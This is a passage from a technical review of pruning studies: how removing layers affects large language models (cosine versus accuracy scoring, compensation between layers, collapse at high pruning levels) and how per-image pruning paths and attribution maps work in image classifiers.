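Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case. Its cosine score is very low, yet deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and to chance on a set of difficult school science questions. This looks like the snowball effect in a real model. It could also be a milder version of what happens with the first layer, if layer 16 supplies some constant that all the later layers depend on. Replacing its output with its average, instead of deleting it, would help distinguish these explanations.

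The two measures also differ in how much they vary with the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a programming one. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on the programming one. Cosine scores look much the same on every dataset, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that some layers are unimportant whatever the task.

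In all three models, the accuracy-based results varied significantly more between datasets than the cosine scores did. Some of this difference is expected because accuracy is a noisier measure. For the mathematics and programming datasets and two others, the "task" was also only to predict the last token of each example correctly, rather than to solve a problem or write a program.

### Scoring a layer by the accuracy it costs

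Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the loss directly. If A is the full model's accuracy, A′ its accuracy without the layer, and r the accuracy of random guessing, then

relevance = 1 − max(A′ − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-way multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 50% with a certain layer removed. Guessing would get 25%, so removing the layer cuts the model's advantage over chance from 55 points to 25. The layer's relevance is the fraction of that advantage lost, 1 − 25/55, or about 0.55. Relevance is 0 if removing the layer doesn't change accuracy, negative if it improves accuracy, and 1 if it brings accuracy to chance or below.

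The formula becomes unstable when the full model is barely better than guessing. Losing two percentage points gives a relevance of 0.04 when the full model's accuracy is 80%, but 0.40 when it is 30%. The score is meaningless when the full model performs at or below chance.

A layer can also score 0 and still affect many answers. If deleting it makes the model fail on a tenth of the questions and succeed on a different tenth that it used to get wrong, the accuracy doesn't change. This may not matter to an engineer, but it matters to someone trying to explain the model, because the layer determined whether the model got a fifth of the questions right.

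A more practical objection to the accuracy score is that it is slow to compute. It needs one pass over the data for each layer, whereas the cosine score needs one pass for all the layers. Removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took an average of 4.6 hours with the accuracy score and 8.6 minutes with the cosine score. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-weight model with the accuracy score would take between one and nine days on two high-end processors.

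The extra hours do buy something. When they scored the layers on a task's own training examples, the pruned LLaMA-3-8B averaged 67.5% over eight benchmarks, against 59.5% with the cosine score and 70.0% for the intact model. But when they wanted one pruned model for all eight, the result depended heavily on the examples used for scoring:

| Data used to score the layers | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
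|---|---|
| a mix from all eight benchmarks | 65.0% |
| easy science questions only | 63.2% |
| general web text | 50.2% |

The cosine score gave about 60% with every dataset used. So the accuracy score is a good measure of which layers this model needs for these examples, but a poor guide to their importance in general.

After some fine-tuning, models that had lost a random quarter of their layers did about as well as models whose removed layers had been chosen carefully.

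### When the rest of the network compensates

As the example of A and B showed, any score based on deleting one layer at a time is unreliable when layers are redundant. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers from Mistral one after another, the remaining layers' scores on the mathematics dataset changed. Layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after some later layers were removed. Several layers were initially harmful, so removing them helped, but they were no longer harmful once layer 23 was gone. Deleting the eight lowest-scoring layers at once left an accuracy of 0.22, while rescoring after every deletion led to a different set of eight and an accuracy of 0.44.

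In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the other layers respond when one is removed. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer when that output goes straight to the final step, skipping the later layers. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and rerun all the later layers.

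For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, even though losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Later layers compensated in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the answer, which the researchers named the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less when an earlier layer was no longer raising it.

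In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Deleting a layer that directly contributes 2 points might therefore lower the score by only 0.6. This recovery comes partly from backup parts and partly from reduced suppression. At layer 23 of 32, the MLPs accounted for almost all of the recovery.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They speculated that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, but didn't test this.

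Other layers may compensate most for the loss of important layers, so removing a layer can understate its importance. Comparing a layer's direct and total effects on the answer helps distinguish an important layer whose loss is compensated for from one that does very little, but only if the layer contributes to the answer directly. Early layers mostly don't, because they affect the answer through later layers.

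Later layers also counteract earlier ones when no layer has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five families, including Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They should point in similar or unrelated directions if each layer simply built on the last. The pattern was absent early in training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

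This makes single deletions harder to interpret. Suppose a layer adds 1 in some direction and the next layer subtracts 0.4 in response. Deleting the first layer removes both the addition and the correction, for a net change of 0.6. Deleting the second leaves a surplus of 0.4, which may make the model fail even if the second layer contributes nothing besides this correction. However, this kind of correction can't be the general reason models survive deletions, because Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2, one of the two families that Lad and colleagues had found to be robust.

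### Do language models use their later layers?

A layer can affect the model's answer without affecting any other layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these two effects by skipping one layer and measuring how much the contribution of every later layer changed. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on arithmetic word problems, because earlier studies had found that models usually tolerate the removal of layers, except on mathematics.

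Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, although the effect on the model's prediction was about as large. They then skipped a layer only while the model processed the earlier part of the text and looked at the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the later layers mostly adjust the current prediction independently and don't produce intermediate results for other layers to build on.

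If models built long chains of intermediate results, harder problems should involve later layers. The researchers tested this with mathematics problems of graded difficulty and with questions that require several facts in sequence. The depth of the influential layers did not depend on the difficulty or the number of steps. However, they used only 20 examples at each level, so this is only modest evidence that there is no difference. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture alone does not explain the fixed depth.

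Csordás and colleagues also compared a small Qwen model with a larger, deeper one by training linear maps to predict each layer's state in the large model from each layer's state in the small one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which they take to mean that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more steps. The pattern of best matches supports this interpretation, but it would look the same if each layer of the large model also contained something new that no map could predict. The size of the prediction errors therefore matters as much as which layers match best.

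*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the question to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. It found that the models under-used their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks. But its measures rely on cosine similarity and the logit lens, which can both overlook a small change that a later layer amplifies. The paper calls for more robust and better-validated measures.

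## How many layers can be removed, and why does the model then fail?

Most middle layers of a language model can be removed one at a time with little loss in performance. Removing many at once is a harder test, because the layers that could compensate for a missing one may be gone too. Two 2024 studies found that popular open models could lose a quarter or more of their layers and still do well on a common exam benchmark. Past a certain point, accuracy fell abruptly to chance.

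### Removing the deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the run of n consecutive layers whose removal should disturb the model least. For every possible starting layer ℓ, they compared the state entering layer ℓ with the state entering layer ℓ + n:

distance = (1/π) · arccos[(x_ℓ · x_ℓ₊ₙ) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_ℓ₊ₙ‖)]

The distance across a run of layers is the angle between the states before and after it at the last token of a text, as a fraction of a half turn, averaged over many texts. The researchers deleted the run with the smallest distance and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model with light fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

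The main test was MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. Accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then dropped to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came when 45% to 55% of the layers were removed from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. The best consecutive layers to remove were usually deep in the model but did not include the last layer.

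*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer separately by its block influence (the cosine score) and deleted the lowest-scoring layers without fine-tuning. Removing nine of Llama2-7B's 32 layers this way reduced its MMLU accuracy only from 45.4% to 44.0%.

Men and colleagues also explain why deep layers tend to get low scores. In the usual transformer design, the state grows longer as layers add to it, while each addition stays about the same size. Suppose the state starts with length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. The cosine score of layer k is then 1 − √(k/(k+1)), which is 0.29 for the first layer and 0.016 for the thirtieth, although both add vectors of the same length. The derivation assumes random weights, so a deep layer's low score is partly due to its position rather than to anything the model has learned.

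Removing layers also does a lot of damage that the exam scores don't show. In a version of Llama2-7B stored at lower numerical precision, removing nine layers left MMLU accuracy unchanged at about 43%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.0 to 40.8. In the standard version, the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.40 to 0.67. On the same task, the score of Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese, fell from 20.82 to 0.04. The 13-billion-weight versions of the two models kept more of their summarising scores, at 75% and 61% respectively. Men and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer.

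Averaging over benchmarks can make the damage look even smaller. The intact Llama2-7B scored 33.0% on a test with three options and 50.0% on one with two. Random guessing would give about the same scores, so pruning could not make the model any worse on these tests.

### Shuffling and repeating the middle layers

The middle layers seem to do different work from one another, so this tolerance probably doesn't come from their being interchangeable. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) kept the outer layers of Llama2-7B in place and changed how the middle ones ran, with no retraining. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre layer should have done little harm if they were interchangeable, but it was the most damaging change tried, worse than skipping them.

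Running the middle layers in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs did less damage than skipping them, and running them in reverse order did even less. The two least harmful changes were running the layers in a random order and running them in parallel several times, with each average used as the next input. Evidently, the layers can still contribute when their input comes from a different layer than it did in training.

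Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a format but perform different functions. The evidence for a shared format is good, but the evidence for different functions is weaker because they also found that repeating the centre layer pushed the state away from anything the later layers normally receive. That could happen even if the original layers did similar work.

The order of the layers mattered most for mathematics and difficult science questions. In one example, the model that ran layers side by side set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated that three items at $16.50 cost $50.50 instead of $49.50.

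### Attention layers are easier to lose than MLPs

Much of the slack seems to be in the attention parts. Tropeano and colleagues report these average accuracies from a study by He and colleagues:

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| LLaMA | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

They also cite Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), who found that Mistral stayed above 60% on MMLU after losing 12 attention layers but fell below 30% after losing only four MLP layers. An MLP usually holds more weights than an attention layer, so these comparisons are not between removals of equal size. Even so, LLaMA lost only a tenth of a percentage point without eight of its attention layers.

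*FinerCut* (2024) describes a method that can remove a layer's attention or its MLP separately. When the method removed a quarter of these parts, it removed mainly attention, including every attention layer from 18 to 28 in Llama3-8B and from 40 to 70 in Llama3-70B. This leaves long runs of MLPs with no attention between them, and the paper suggests that the MLPs in a run jointly process the output of the last attention layer before it.

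The final layer shows the same contrast. Men and colleagues found that removing the last attention part raised Llama2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing the last MLP raised it to 12.35. They think this MLP works as part of the output step, which would explain why pruning methods need to keep the last layer.

*GatePrune* (2025) proposes that deep attention layers become functionally inert, and it selects layers to remove using only their weights. This fits an earlier result from Csordás and colleagues that what the later layers do at one token has almost no effect on the tokens that follow. Since attention moves information between tokens, it may have little left to do in those layers.

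Late attention can still matter. Halawi and colleagues found late heads in GPT-J that copy labels from examples in the prompt, which many benchmarks would not reveal. Attention also seems less expendable when a model has less of it. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) measured layer importance in Nemotron-H 8B, which replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, another way of carrying information along a text. The first attention layer was among the least important layers in the model, but the other attention layers mattered more than the layers next to them.

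### Does reasoning need more layers than recall?

Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy survived heavy pruning, but the model's predictions of ordinary text got worse with every layer removed, so pruning had to be harming some abilities. They suggested that the deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or for writing many tokens before giving an answer.

Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama-2-70B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Accuracy on both fell as soon as they removed any layers. On a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed flat at first, as it had on the ordinary version. They took these results as initial evidence that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deep ones help with reasoning.

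The written-reasoning test is weak, however. The intact model got about 69% of MMLU questions right when it answered directly and about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning. If the written steps were not helping the intact model, damage to them might not affect the score.

Hinostroza and colleagues challenged the HellaSwag result. They repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, and the cosine score gave a similar pattern, with losses on both reasoning tasks. They then ranked layers by how much accuracy fell when each one was removed. With this ranking, the model still scored above 75% on HellaSwag after losing seven of its 32 layers (22%), compared with about 79% when intact. The immediate drop therefore seems to come largely from removing the wrong layers.

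This is only a partial reply, because LLaMA-3-8B is much smaller than the model Gromov and colleagues tested, and the new ranking used HellaSwag's own training questions. The new experiment also removed layers one at a time from anywhere in the model, whereas the original removed a single block of consecutive layers. On GSM8K, the better ranking prevented serious losses for only about the first two layers removed. The result does show that claims about which layers a task needs depend on how one chooses the layers to remove. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kim and colleagues (2026) that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models change substantially with the objective used to score them.

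Mathematical ability still suffers even after much heavier retraining. *Minitron-SSM* describes removing between 4 and 26 layers from Nemotron-H 8B, then training the result on 126 billion tokens by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Gromov and colleagues' longest healing run used almost 400 times fewer tokens. Scores on tests of core knowledge were largely unaffected in *Minitron-SSM*, but mathematics and coding got significantly worse.

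These tasks require the model to write a long answer as well as reason, so we can't tell from them which of the two is failing. Errors can build up quickly in a long answer. Suppose that pruning gives each token a 1% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the answer. A one-token answer is then right 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution is right only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the time. The $50.50 in Sun and colleagues' example is a mistake of this kind, because every later sum depends on it.

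On the evidence so far, this second explanation deserves more weight than Gromov and colleagues gave it. Pruned models still do fairly well on HellaSwag, where they only pick an option, if the layers to remove are chosen carefully. But their performance collapses on summarising news, which is not usually considered a reasoning task. Removing layers can also harm recall. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Shortened LLaMA*, in which layer-pruned models did worse on factual questions and long responses, even after retraining. A better test would use the same problems twice, once with a direct answer and once with a long solution that the intact model benefits from.

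### The point where the right option takes the lead

Shi and colleagues tried to explain why accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapses so suddenly. They pruned three models gradually and watched how the answer formed inside each shortened version. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute the block influence of every remaining layer on 256 science questions, and delete the layer with the lowest score.
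2. Measure the accuracy of the shortened model and read each of its layers with the logit lens.
3. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set threshold, return to the full model, delete the same number of layers in one go, and continue from there.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The third step can restore removed layers. The first seven layers removed from Llama3-8B were layers 18 to 24, but the version with eight layers removed lacked layers 21 to 28, so layers 18 to 20 had been restored.

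The analysis uses two measures at each layer. The decision margin is the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong options, averaged over questions. If a layer gives the correct option a logit of 2.0 and the highest wrong option 2.5, the margin for that question is −0.5. Option frequency is the share of questions on which a layer favours each option, which shows, for example, whether it picks "A" every time.

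In the full models, the margin was negative through the early layers and then rose sharply above zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the "silent phase" and those after it the "decisive phase". The model's choices still changed during the silent phase. Up to about layer 13 of Llama3-8B, one option dominated whatever the question, and over the next few layers the choices spread across the options.

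Pruning mostly removed decisive layers first, which shrank the margin, but the margin still became positive by the end of the model. Once pruning reached the silent layers, the margin stayed negative through to the output and accuracy collapsed. The proposed explanation is that the silent layers prepare the decision, so a model that loses too many of them reaches its output before the decision can form. If so, models with a later transition should tolerate losing fewer layers. Consistent with this, the transition layer correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers a model could lose before collapsing.

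To see what a collapsed model retained, the researchers removed half of Llama3-8B's layers and compared its states with those of the full model. The pruned model's final state most resembled the full model's state at layer 24 when averaged over all tokens, but at layer 9 for the token where the model gives its answer. On this interpretation, the pruned model still processes the question to an advanced stage but never turns the result into a choice, so a sudden fall in accuracy need not mean that the model lost the relevant knowledge at that point.

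### Problems with the two phases

The correlation of −0.96 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers several tasks but only three models, with transitions at layers 18, 19 and 30. It therefore mostly compares one Qwen model with two Llama models, and anything else that makes Qwen fragile would produce a similar correlation. Gromov and colleagues had already found that an older Qwen family collapsed earlier than Llama-2.

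The paper's own single-layer tests on Llama3-8B also suggest that the phase matters less than the particular layer:

| Layers removed | Phase | Difficult science questions | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | silent | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| 17 | silent | 72.3% | 68.7% |
| 18 | transition | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| 19 | decisive | 82.7% | 75.9% |
| 17 and 18 | silent and transition | 55.0% | 59.2% |
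| 18 and 19 | transition and decisive | 65.7% | 66.6% |

Removing layer 16 or layer 19 did about equally little harm, while removing layer 17 did much more. Layer 17 was also the first silent layer that the iterative procedure removed from Llama3-8B, at 37.5% pruning. Shi and colleagues describe the model as having collapsed at that level. The collapse could be due to the loss of the silent phase or just the loss of layer 17.

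Qwen3-4B is a clearer counterexample. The fourth layer removed was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, but the paper treats the resulting model as not yet collapsed. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues skipped layers around the middle of Llama2-7B, before its transition at layer 19, performance declined gradually. The iterative procedure usually removes silent layers only after many others, so it is hard to tell whether the model fails because these layers are especially important or because it has too few layers left.

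The researchers also added random noise to the states, which reduced the margin much more in the silent phase. But noise added early passes through more layers, which can amplify it. An early layer could therefore seem more fragile without having any special role in the decision.

The phases also depend on the logit lens, so a negative margin may only mean that the answer is in a format the output step cannot yet decode. The point where the average margin crosses zero may not be where most answers become correct. For example, margins of +4, −1 and −1 have a positive average, although two of the three answers are wrong.

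Llama2-7B showed no transition on HellaSwag. Its margin was negative at every layer even before pruning, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its very low accuracy on that task. The account cannot explain how pruning damages a model on a task where the intact model never reaches the decisive phase. In the same case, the answer-token states of the pruned and full models remained similar in the deep layers while accuracy was at chance, so similar states do not guarantee that a model can choose the right answer.

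Shi and colleagues studied only multiple-choice tasks and leave open-ended writing to future work, so the "redundant" decisive layers may be essential for writing. The first nine layers their procedure removed from Llama2-7B were all in the decisive phase. When Men and colleagues used block influence to remove nine layers from the same model, it almost lost its ability to summarise, while its exam score stayed about the same.

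### What fine-tuning restores

Gromov and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, deleting the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy fell quickly without healing, but with it the results were close to those from removing the carefully chosen run of layers. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where two distant layers now meet, rather than teaching the model new knowledge. As more layers were removed, the healed models' predictions of ordinary text worsened slowly and smoothly, even past the point where their MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

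How much the choice of layers matters after fine-tuning depends on how many are gone. Hinostroza and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score, then compared three ways of choosing layers in fine-tuned models:

| Share removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

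With 25% of the network removed, the first two methods scored 60.5 and 59.6, and random choice was competitive. Fine-tuning can apparently make up for a poor choice of what to remove when most of the network remains, but not when half of it is gone.

Retraining also had limits in other studies. Men and colleagues replaced the deleted layers of Llama2-7B with small MLPs and retrained it, which raised its summarising score from 0.67 to 4.89, far below the original 19.40. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama2-7B on science questions helped when they had skipped less than about 30% of the layers and hurt when they had skipped more.

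Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning partly restored the decision transition in Llama3-8B with 12 layers removed, but not with 13 or 14. They take this to mean that the remaining model is too shallow to form a decision, but three passes through the fine-tuning data may not have been enough. Removing 13 layers leaves 19, so training a 19-layer model from scratch would help to show whether depth is the limit.

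Fine-tuning can also teach a model things the original did not do well. Shi and colleagues removed 10 layers from Llama3-8B and then fine-tuned it, and it scored 94.6% on HellaSwag. Hinostroza and colleagues measured about 79% for the intact model without fine-tuning. The two groups may have tested differently, but a gap this large suggests that the shortened model learned a good deal about the task during fine-tuning, so its score is poor evidence of what the removed layers did in the original.

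## Which neurons and filters does an image classifier need for one prediction?

Deleting a layer and measuring accuracy over a whole dataset shows how much a network depends on that layer on average, but a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object may use only some of its parts to classify a photograph of a fish. Several methods therefore prune an image classifier for one image at a time. Researchers freeze the weights, remove units as long as the prediction holds, and treat the remaining units as the path behind that prediction.

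The units are usually filters or neurons. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and its responses form a map called a channel. A neuron is usually a single entry in that map, although some papers use the word for the whole filter.

### A gate on every channel

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached a number called a gate to each channel of VGG-16. The network multiplies the channel by its gate λ, so a gate of 0 removes the channel and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. For each image, they searched for the gates that minimise

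loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ |λ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the full network and the gated network give to category i. The first term is lowest when the two networks agree. The second penalizes every gate above zero, with the weight γ set to 0.05. The true category does not appear in the formula, so the method can also find a path behind a wrong prediction.

The search starts with every gate at 1 and adjusts the gates 30 times. It rules out negative gates, which would reverse a channel's effect. Among the settings that keep the network's top prediction, it selects the one with the lowest loss. If no setting keeps that prediction, the "path" is the whole network.

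On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the paths contained an average of 13.5% of the channels. Two simpler procedures, which repeatedly removed the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest values until the answer changed, kept about 89%. The selection rule guarantees that accuracy stays at 70.79%, so the share of images with the right category among the top five answers is more informative. It fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

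Some of the advantage over the simpler procedures may come from allowing gates to rise as high as 10, which lets the remaining channels make up for the missing ones. A path with gates of 1.2 and 0.7 reweights the original network instead of only switching parts of it off.

Wang, Su and colleagues also ran the reverse test, switching off path channels in the full network. Removing the 1% of path channels with the largest gates, about five of VGG-16's roughly 4,000 channels, cut accuracy by about 34%. Removing the whole path brought accuracy close to zero. So the path is necessary as well as sufficient, at least roughly. A comparison with equally active channels outside the path would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from losing those particular channels.

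### Using paths to detect altered images

The roughly 4,000 gate values for an image can serve as a description of how the network processed it. In the higher layers, images of the same category had similar gates. The gates also separated different kinds of picture within a category. For the tench, a fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. Crowd workers compared groupings for 100 categories and judged the gate-based grouping more consistent 52% of the time and the grouping based on the network's ordinary activations more consistent 22% of the time.

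The main application was to adversarial images, which are altered almost invisibly to make the network give a wrong answer. In one example, the network classified an altered photograph of a tabby cat as a "car wheel". The altered photograph's gates resembled those of the original in the early layers, but came to resemble those of real car wheels in the later layers.

Wang, Su and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell real images from altered ones by their gates. With one to ten training images per category, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.92, compared with 0.85 for an earlier method. They tested only attacks aimed at a chosen wrong category. Attacks without a target usually change the prediction to a similar category, such as another kind of cat, and the paths for similar categories are hard to tell apart.

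These results show that the gates carry information about the image, but are weaker evidence that the gates reveal how the network went wrong. The search chooses gates that preserve the answer "car wheel", so it has to keep late channels that lead to that answer. The altered image's path would therefore somewhat resemble the paths of real car wheels even if the network had reached the answer in an unusual way.

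### When pruning activates silent neurons

The objection of Khakzar and colleagues applies here: a path that preserves the answer may contain neurons that were inactive, or "dead", in the original run. A small example shows how this happens. Let a and b be two neurons that both output 1, and let the next layer compute

c = max(0, a)
d = max(0, 2b − 3a)
score = c + d/2

| Run | a | b | c | d | Score |
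|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the full network, the path through a and c produces the score, while d is inactive because a suppresses it. If the search removes a, d becomes active and produces the same score. The path through b and d therefore satisfies the pruning objective, even though the full network did not use it on this input.

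The gate method can also select paths far from the originally active neurons. Khakzar and colleagues found that its paths stayed fairly close to those neurons when every gate started at 1, as in the 2018 experiments, but drifted much further away when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. The loss was the same in both cases, so the starting values must have kept the 2018 paths realistic. The 2018 paper does not discuss the choice of starting values.

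They instead score every neuron in the intact network and keep the highest-scoring ones, without checking whether the pruned network still makes the same prediction. They tried two scores. One multiplies the neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of removing the neuron. The other averages that slope while the activations rise from zero to their actual values, which approximates the Shapley value. In the example, both methods give a and c a score of 1 and b and d a score of 0, so both select the path that the full network used.

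The exact Shapley value within the first layer would give a and b 0.5 each, because b can produce the score when a is missing. The approximations credit only the neuron that produced the score in this run. This is arguably better for explaining one prediction, but the method will not find backup neurons such as b.

Dead neurons always score zero because both formulas multiply by the activation, so their absence from the selected paths isn't evidence that the paths are right. Excluding them also relies on the assumption that an inactive neuron contributes nothing. Khakzar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that zero activation means the neuron's pattern is missing from the image. But a missing pattern can affect the prediction. If a stripe detector lowers the score for "horse", its inactivity on a photograph of a horse is part of the reason the network predicts "horse" instead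 of "zebra". Replacing the detector's output with its average over many images, instead of with zero, would show this effect.

Measuring importance again after each removal helps when parts of the network can compensate for each other. But it can mislead when the aim is to explain one run, since it may give high scores to neurons that became active only because of the pruning.

### From a path to a map of pixels

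A list of neurons doesn't explain much to a person looking at a photograph. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) used pruning to produce attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. It came out two years before the paper on critical pathways.

The simplest map of pixel importance is the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when each pixel changes slightly. In a large network it tends to be noisy, with high scores scattered across the background. The 2019 method first scores each neuron by its activation times its slope, removes the lowest scorers, and then computes the gradient of the pruned network. In ResNet-50 it removed 70% of the neurons, which changed the output by 15% on average. About half the neurons could be removed without changing the output. The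 method takes little compute because it needs only two backward passes.

The researchers used a test called remove-and-retrain to check whether a map marks important pixels. They erased the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trained a new network on the damaged images, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the erased pixels were not very important. Maps from moderately pruned networks did better on this test than maps from the full network, but removing 95% of the neurons made the maps worse again.

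In the same test, the researchers searched for adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes that raise the network's output. In the full network, these changes fell mainly on unimportant pixels. Removing only the dead neurons moved them to more important pixels. This suggests that adversarial changes work partly by activating neurons that the original image did not activate.

Pathway gradient, the 2021 method, selects a path of neurons by their contribution to the prediction, holds every other neuron at its original value, and takes the gradient through the path. Khakzar and colleagues proved that the resulting network is linear in a small region around the image, so the gradient is stable there. In the table below, lower remove-and-retrain scores are better, and Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

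| Map | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients, computed on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Pathway gradient, using integrated gradients on neurons | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons instead of pixels made a large difference. The researchers suggest this is because a neuron responds to a group of related pixels, such as those of one object, while removing a single pixel rarely matters. But Grad-CAM, which combines the channels of the last convolutional layer into a heat map, did about equally well without selecting a path, so good maps don't require finding the right path.

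The pixel tests also didn't compare paths found by pruning with paths chosen by contribution, which is the comparison most relevant to the objection. Khakzar and colleagues left it out because they considered it senseless to make maps from paths found by pruning. The tests also can't show that a path would be sufficient with all other neurons off, because those neurons keep their original values, which leaves the output unchanged by construction.

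For a more direct comparison, the researchers restricted VGG-16 to 2% of its neurons and searched for an input image that would produce the strongest response. For a photograph of figs, the search produced images of figs when the paths were chosen by contribution, but something like noise when they were found by pruning, unless the gates had started at 1. This is the best evidence in the paper that the two kinds of path differ in content, although it rests on visual examples.

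### Sub-networks for a whole category

Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), looked for one sub-network per category instead of one per image. They froze the original weights and trained a mask over the channels using only photographs of one category, such as goldfish. The objective rewards the correct answer and penalises both active channels and differences between each layer's masked output and its original output. After training, they rounded each mask value to on or off.

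The average accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 99.9%, and VGG-16 and a third network also reached 99.9%. Hu and colleagues tested each sub-network only on images of its own category, so these scores are not strong evidence that the network contains a separate part for each category. A program that answers "goldfish" to everything would score 100% on photographs of goldfish. The researchers acknowledge that their sub-networks can output the target category regardless of the image.

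They therefore ran another test, in which they combined four photographs into one image and gave it to the sub-network for one of the four categories. At each layer, they measured how many of the most active positions lay on the photograph of that category. In VGG-16, this share began to rise at the eighth layer and peaked in the last two. In ResNet-50, it peaked before the last layer. The selected channels therefore respond to the right object, which the 99.9% figure could not show. However, the test only measures where channels are active, so it doesn't establish whether the sub-network can recognise a goldfish.

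Hu and colleagues also suggest that networks confuse categories because their sub-networks are similar. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the sub-network for the correct category overlapped by 78.6% with the one for the mistaken category and by 73.7% with those for other categories. Across four networks and two datasets, the difference ranged from 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points. This difference is consistent but small, and one would expect it even if similar sub-networks didn't cause the mistakes. Toy poodles and miniature poodles look alike, so the network is likely both to confuse them and to use similar channels for them. The overlap also can't explain why the network misclassified one image of a poodle and not another.

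### The filters a whole network depends on

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used the Shapley value to rank all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. They measured each filter's contribution to accuracy, and removed a filter by replacing its output with its average over a set of images. The filters could be added in an astronomical number of orders, so they estimated the values as follows:

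1. Put the filters in a random order and remove them one at a time, recording how much accuracy changes at each step.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below a set threshold, and count the remaining filters in that order as having no effect.
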